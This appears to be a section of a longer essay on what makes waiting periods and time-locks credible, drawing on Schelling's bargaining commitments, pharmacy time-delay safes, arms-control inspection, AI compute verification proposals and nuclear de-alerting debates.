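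Locke's argument works best when the person deciding is neither under pressure nor likely to profit. Some invented figures for the facility show how much this matters. Suppose a real emergency comes once every five years, and waiting the full 30 days would then cost 50,000. An override would save an average of 10,000 a year. If the operator alone can use it, and this adds a 2% yearly chance of a wrongful change that costs users a million, the expected loss is 20,000 a year and the override isn't worth having. If two outside organisations also have to agree, and that cuts the chance to 0.2%, the expected loss falls to 2,000 a year and the override is worthwhile.

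The facility could therefore let the operator suspend a faulty rule for up to three days without anyone else's approval, and install a repair early if both organisations sign it. The repair would expire after 30 days unless it had completed the ordinary notice period by then. Changes to who may read users' data could not take effect early, because a later review cannot undo the disclosure.

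## What makes people trust a delay

Even if the shared computing facility had a sound lock and a careful emergency procedure, its users might not believe in either. They would then act as if there were no wait and move their data out at the first rumour of a change. Some delays, like the one on a shop's safe, have no effect unless people believe in them.

### The advantage of being unable to comply

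Thomas Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) explains how people can gain by giving up a choice. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer wants to pay $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe that is their final offer. So the buyer bets a third party $5,000 that they won't pay more than $16,000. Paying more would now cost the buyer over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to them. The seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale.

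The bet works only if the buyer can't get out of it and the seller knows that. If the seller can't see the commitment, the buyer has given up flexibility for nothing.

The third party is the weak point, because the seller can offer them a small sum to cancel the bet and threaten to sell for $16,000 if they refuse, leaving them with nothing. Schelling's remedy is to bet with many people, so that negotiating with all of them costs too much. In a related example, the third party is an institution whose business depends on never renegotiating. Designers who want to stop key holders from opening a lock early can likewise choose many holders, or holders with a reputation to lose. But the seller would have to win over everyone who took the bet, whereas any three holders can open a three-of-five lock.

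Another of Schelling's examples is a kind of time-lock. The buyer is an agent whose board has authorised $16,000 and can't meet again for several months. Arguing won't help the seller, because nobody can approve a higher price before then. But if the seller has made a similar commitment to $19,000, there is no sale, although both sides would have gained from one.

### Binding oneself and binding others

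Schelling's buyer wants to influence someone else, but people may also want protection from themselves. Ulysses had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them. *Ulysses Revisited* (2009), a chapter by the social theorist Jon Elster, lists reasons people bind themselves, including passion and changing preferences. They can remove an option, make it more expensive, or delay access to it. *Don't burn your bridge before you come to it* (Elster, 2003) separates strategic commitments, like the buyer's bet, from nonstrategic ones, like Ulysses' ropes.

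It is less clear that a group can bind itself. *Ulysses Unbound* (2009), a companion chapter, discusses the old idea that a constitution protects a society from its own unwise decisions. It quotes Spinoza on the Persians, who worshipped their kings as gods but gave them no power to repeal established laws.

A society, however, has no equivalent of Ulysses's crew, who had wax in their ears and ignored his orders to untie him. If enough of its members want a rule gone, they can repeal it, reinterpret it or ignore it, as Ethereum's users did after the theft from The DAO.

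Elster later decided that he had taken the comparison too seriously, partly because the historian Jens Arup Seip had remarked that in politics people only try to limit others. Seip's remark applies to many waiting periods. A majority that adopts a 30-day wait also imposes it on the minority that voted against it and on everyone who joins later.

A delay is easier for a group to keep than a permanent ban. Members who change their minds can get what they want by waiting, so they have less reason to repeal the rule. A month-long delay protects them from decisions they would regret within the month, but not from a lasting change of opinion.

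### Safes that make robbers wait

Pharmacies provide some of the best evidence that a known wait changes behaviour. Robbers want opioids and other controlled drugs, so many pharmacies keep these in safes that open only after a delay of some minutes. CVS Health's *Preventing pharmacy diversion with time delay safes* explains that staff can't override the delay and that pharmacies post prominent signs about it. CVS, a large US chain, first installed the safes in Indianapolis in 2015 and has since put them in more than 9,000 pharmacies, according to Newsday's *CVS installs time-delay pharmacy safes at 140 Long Island stores*.

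Walgreens began using time-delayed safes in Washington State in 2009. It told Drug Topics that it expanded the programme after robberies fell, and that banks and shops widely use the same method. In Canada, British Columbia began requiring the safes in 2015, and Alberta followed in July 2022. The Alberta College of Pharmacy, which regulates the profession in the province, cites British Columbia's results, and its *Time-delayed safes are working* (2023) gives early figures for Calgary.

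| Place | Reported result | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Indianapolis region, 158 CVS stores | 70% fewer robberies within a year | CVS |
| British Columbia | 94% fewer robberies | Alberta's regulator |
| Calgary | 58 robberies in 2022, most of them before the rule took effect on 1 July | Alberta's regulator |
| Washington State, Walgreens stores | A decrease, with no figure | Walgreens |

All of these are before-and-after comparisons, without a matched group of pharmacies that had no safes. CVS chose Indianapolis because the city was having many robberies, and a city picked in an unusually bad year would probably improve somewhat anyway. Robbers could also have switched to other chains. The 70% figure that the Arizona Attorney General's Office repeats is CVS's own count.

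The result from British Columbia is stronger because the requirement applied across the province, so robbers couldn't just go to a pharmacy without a safe. An unusually bad year is also unlikely to explain a 94% fall. The figure comes from a regulator, but the regulator was using it to justify its own rule. Calgary's figures are weak evidence, since "most" of 58 robberies could mean 30 before July and 28 after. Police in Toronto and neighbouring Peel also report declines, according to CP24's *Police say pharmacy robberies plummeted in Toronto*.

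The safes probably prevent robberies, but these figures don't show how many, or what happens in the robberies that still take place. CBS News asked CVS whether a robber might turn violent instead of waiting, and CVS didn't answer directly. If robberies became rarer but more violent, a count of robberies would show the drop but not the added violence.

A detective quoted by the Alberta regulator expects the safes to work better once everyone knows that every pharmacy has one. A single shop's sign could be a bluff, but a legal requirement makes that unlikely. Robbers don't need to know the exact delay. Walgreens said only that its safes stay locked for several minutes.

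### The inspector and the host

A robber can learn from other robbers' failures that the signs are true. Rival governments have few such failures to learn from, so they need some way to inspect each other's locks while protecting their own secrets.

Arms inspectors have faced this problem for decades when counting the warheads on a missile, because the host doesn't want them to learn how the warheads are built. *De-Alerting of U.S. Nuclear Forces* (Bailey and Barish, 1998), a critique from the Lawrence Livermore weapons laboratory, describes the compromise used at the time. The host covered the warheads, and the inspectors checked only whether each position on the missile was occupied.

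Inspections become harder when they require a device, such as a radiation detector or an electronic seal. The host has to worry that a device brought by the inspector contains a hidden recorder or transmitter, and the inspector has to worry that one supplied by the host will always indicate compliance. Taking the device apart would reassure the side that did it but give the other side a new reason for suspicion.

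Random choice can help an inspector trust a device that the host built. Suppose the host builds ten identical devices to a design that both sides have approved. The inspector picks one at random to install and takes the other nine away to dismantle. If the host has rigged one device, the inspector has a one-in-ten chance of installing it and otherwise discovers the cheating. If the host has rigged two or more, the inspector is certain to take at least one away. The installed device never leaves the host's site, so it can't carry secrets out, and its display can be limited to "yes" or "no".

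This assumes that dismantling a device reveals any tampering. That is plausible for a simple counter but not for an AI chip with billions of transistors, where someone could hide a few extra circuits.

*Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, examines the same problem in AI. It calls the side being checked the Prover and the side checking it the Verifier. A data centre may hold a company's model weights or a military's plans, so the Prover can't let the Verifier look around freely.

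In one proposed scheme, the Prover installs simple, single-purpose monitoring hardware in its data centres. The Prover and the Verifier also build a separate data centre whose hardware and software each side has checked. This centre could analyse confidential records and report to the Verifier only whether the records comply with the agreement.

Harack and colleagues judge that states can't yet verify compliance with rules on data-centre computations, but could after five years of serious effort. They expect only limited verification for AI-enabled weapons, even then. Their assumptions are deliberately pessimistic. For example, they assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres, all of which would need checking.

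A waiting period is particularly hard to verify because the Prover has to show that nobody ran a copy of the model anywhere. The Verifier therefore has to account for every group of machines big enough to run it.

O'Gara and colleagues point out that developers who suspect their rivals of breaking a rule may break it too, so as not to fall behind. Reliable checks would remove that reason for breaking it, which would be a large benefit. The hardware used for the checks would have to resist skilled attackers, possibly including governments, because if one side rigged its check, only the honest side would wait.

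### Taking missiles off alert

Governments and researchers have argued for decades about imposing a delay on nuclear missiles. On 25 January 1995, Russian radar crews saw a rocket rising off the coast of Norway. President Boris Yeltsin activated the electronic case used to order a nuclear launch, which no Russian leader had done before in an emergency. After about eight minutes, only a few minutes before the deadline for responding to an attack, officers determined that the rocket was heading out to sea. It was carrying instruments to study the northern lights, and Norway's advance notice hadn't reached the right people.

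*Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert* (Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel, 1997) used this incident to argue for de-alerting, which means adding physical steps that make a launch take longer. At the time, the United States and Russia could have fired more than 5,000 warheads at each other within half an hour. If missiles needed hours or days of preparation, leaders would have to wait out a false alarm.

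The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* (2016) points out that the measures easiest to check usually take longest to undo:

| Measure | Time needed to reverse it | Can a rival check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Set the safety switch in each silo | Perhaps half a day for 450 missiles | With difficulty |
| Keep submarines at sea on low alert | About a day | Not without elaborate arrangements |
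| Disable the silo lids | Until heavy equipment arrives, or less with explosives | Partly |
| Store the warheads separately | Weeks | By satellite and inspection, apart from hidden spares |

One precedent dates from September 1991, when President George H. W. Bush ordered 450 Minuteman II missiles off alert and crews set the switches within two days. A week after Bush's order, Mikhail Gorbachev ordered more than 500 Soviet land-based missiles deactivated. Neither leader waited for a new treaty. But as Bailey and Barish note, the American missiles were already due for destruction, so the episode doesn't show that a country would accept a delay on weapons it means to keep.

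Bailey and Barish's main objection is that missiles taken off alert make a tempting target. In a crisis, each side would rush to ready its missiles first. Suppose one country needs 12 hours and the other needs 24. If they start together, the faster one has 12 hours to attack missiles that can't yet be fired. The slower country knows this and has a reason to start early, which alarms the faster one. The Obama administration raised the same concern in its review of nuclear policy, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, and kept the missiles on alert.

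They also doubt that inspections would work. Inspectors can see that a warhead has left a missile, but they can't rule out a spare hidden elsewhere. And in a crisis, when reassurance matters most, the host would probably treat foreign inspectors as enemy agents and restrict their access.

Karas (2001), in *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, compares the two countries to gunslingers at a poker table who have left their guns with the barkeeper. They can still fetch the guns and fight, but fetching them gives the players time to consider whether the quarrel is worth dying for. Karas, a researcher at Sandia National Laboratories, liked the principle but found no measure that convincingly met every requirement, including visibility, cost and equal re-arming times.

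The Union of Concerned Scientists, which supports de-alerting, replies that countries race to put their missiles back on alert only if they think they need them ready. American submarines can hide at sea and retaliate after an attack, so the United States could give up the option of launching on a warning and leave its land-based missiles off alert throughout a crisis. This removes the race as long as the president sticks to the plan, but a president could abandon this policy rule during the crisis it was meant for.

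Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, proposes doing without inspections. A missile that isn't ready to launch can't be launched by mistake, whether or not anyone else knows its status. Each country could therefore secretly take its missiles off alert and sometimes secretly return them to alert. An attacker would never know when to strike, and neither country would see the other begin to re-arm. Podvig accepts that a secret measure can't build confidence between the two countries.

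Podvig's argument is persuasive for preventing accidents. It also shows that a delay can protect its owner from their own mistakes even if nobody else believes in it. But a secret delay is useless for reassuring or deterring other people, just as a pharmacy's time-delay safe doesn't deter robbers unless there is a sign about the delay.

Ford, writing for the Hudson Institute, suggests asking how much time leaders have to decide and treating alert levels as only one part of that question. General James Cartwright, a former commander of US nuclear forces, recommended 24 to 72 hours.

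The inspections that Blair and colleagues were counting on have ended. In 2023, Russia stopped complying with the verification rules of New START, the last treaty limiting the two arsenals (Union of Concerned Scientists, *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits*, 2026). The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 (Liang, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*, 2026). It had also barred each side from interfering with the other's monitoring satellites, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* warns that analysts might now take a blinded satellite as a sign that an attack has begun.

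### Six conditions for trust

People have good reason to rely on a delay that is meant for their benefit if it meets six conditions. Technology can help with all of them, but it can't fully guarantee any:

| Condition | What technology can supply | What it can't supply |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can inspect the lock | Public code, seals, attestations | Permission to enter the site |
| Nobody keeps a shortcut | Secrets created in separate shares | Proof that someone erased a copy |
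| The terms can't change faster than the delay | A lock that also covers its own settings | Protection if people abandon the whole system |
| Release is sure to come | A countdown that needs no operator | Someone to maintain the system for decades |
| Those affected can act during the wait | Alerts and a way to cancel | Attention, or somewhere else to go |
| Those affected accept whoever set the rule | A record of who approved it | The right to decide |

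A safety switch inside a missile silo gives a rival little assurance, because the rival can't see it and a crew can quickly reverse it. Stored warheads are easier to verify while inspectors can visit, but a host country can withdraw permission, as Russia did in 2023. Blair and colleagues suggested electronic seals that report by satellite. A host could block those signals too, but their sudden absence would at least be a warning.

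Whether a shortcut past a delay matters depends on who can use it. The maker of a pharmacy safe may well be able to open it early, but won't be there during a robbery. The flaw in the ceremony for Ethereum's VDF was more serious because anyone who read the transcript might have been able to use it.

Schelling's board of directors meets the condition on changing the terms, because it can't raise the price before its next meeting. Anthropic's 14-day wait doesn't, because it is only a policy rule. New START fails less obviously. It had a withdrawal clause, but Russia stopped the inspections without using it, and a rule about leaving an agreement does little if a party can stay in and ignore the parts it dislikes.

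People bound by a delay also need to trust that it will end. Pharmacists can accept a safe that opens within minutes, because their patients still get their medicine. But a missile may not work again after a shutdown. Bailey and Barish compare missiles to light bulbs, which tend to fail when someone switches them on. A commander who worries about this has good reason to oppose a shutdown.

A delay helps only people who can act during it. The Russian officers in 1995 could track the rocket for a few more minutes, but with a day they could have telephoned Norway. Blockchain users likewise need an exit window long enough to withdraw their funds.

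Alberta's safes meet the last condition well. The pharmacy regulator already had the authority to set standards, it consulted the police, and its rule covers every community pharmacy. The rule doesn't depend on the robbers' consent. AI chips are a harder case. O'Gara and colleagues assume that democratic nations would agree on the rules for large-scale computing. A government outside that group could fully understand the lock and still see it as foreign control of its computers, an objection that also applies to remote shut-off. Stronger hardware would make that government more resistant, because it would have less chance of escaping rules it never accepted.

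The shared computing facility has a smaller version of this problem, because someone has to choose the two outside organisations that sign early repairs. If the operator chooses them, users may suspect that it picked organisations friendly to it, and the signatures would not disprove this. The universities and companies that use the facility could elect them instead, but they would first have to agree whether a company that stores half the data should get more votes than a university that stores very little.
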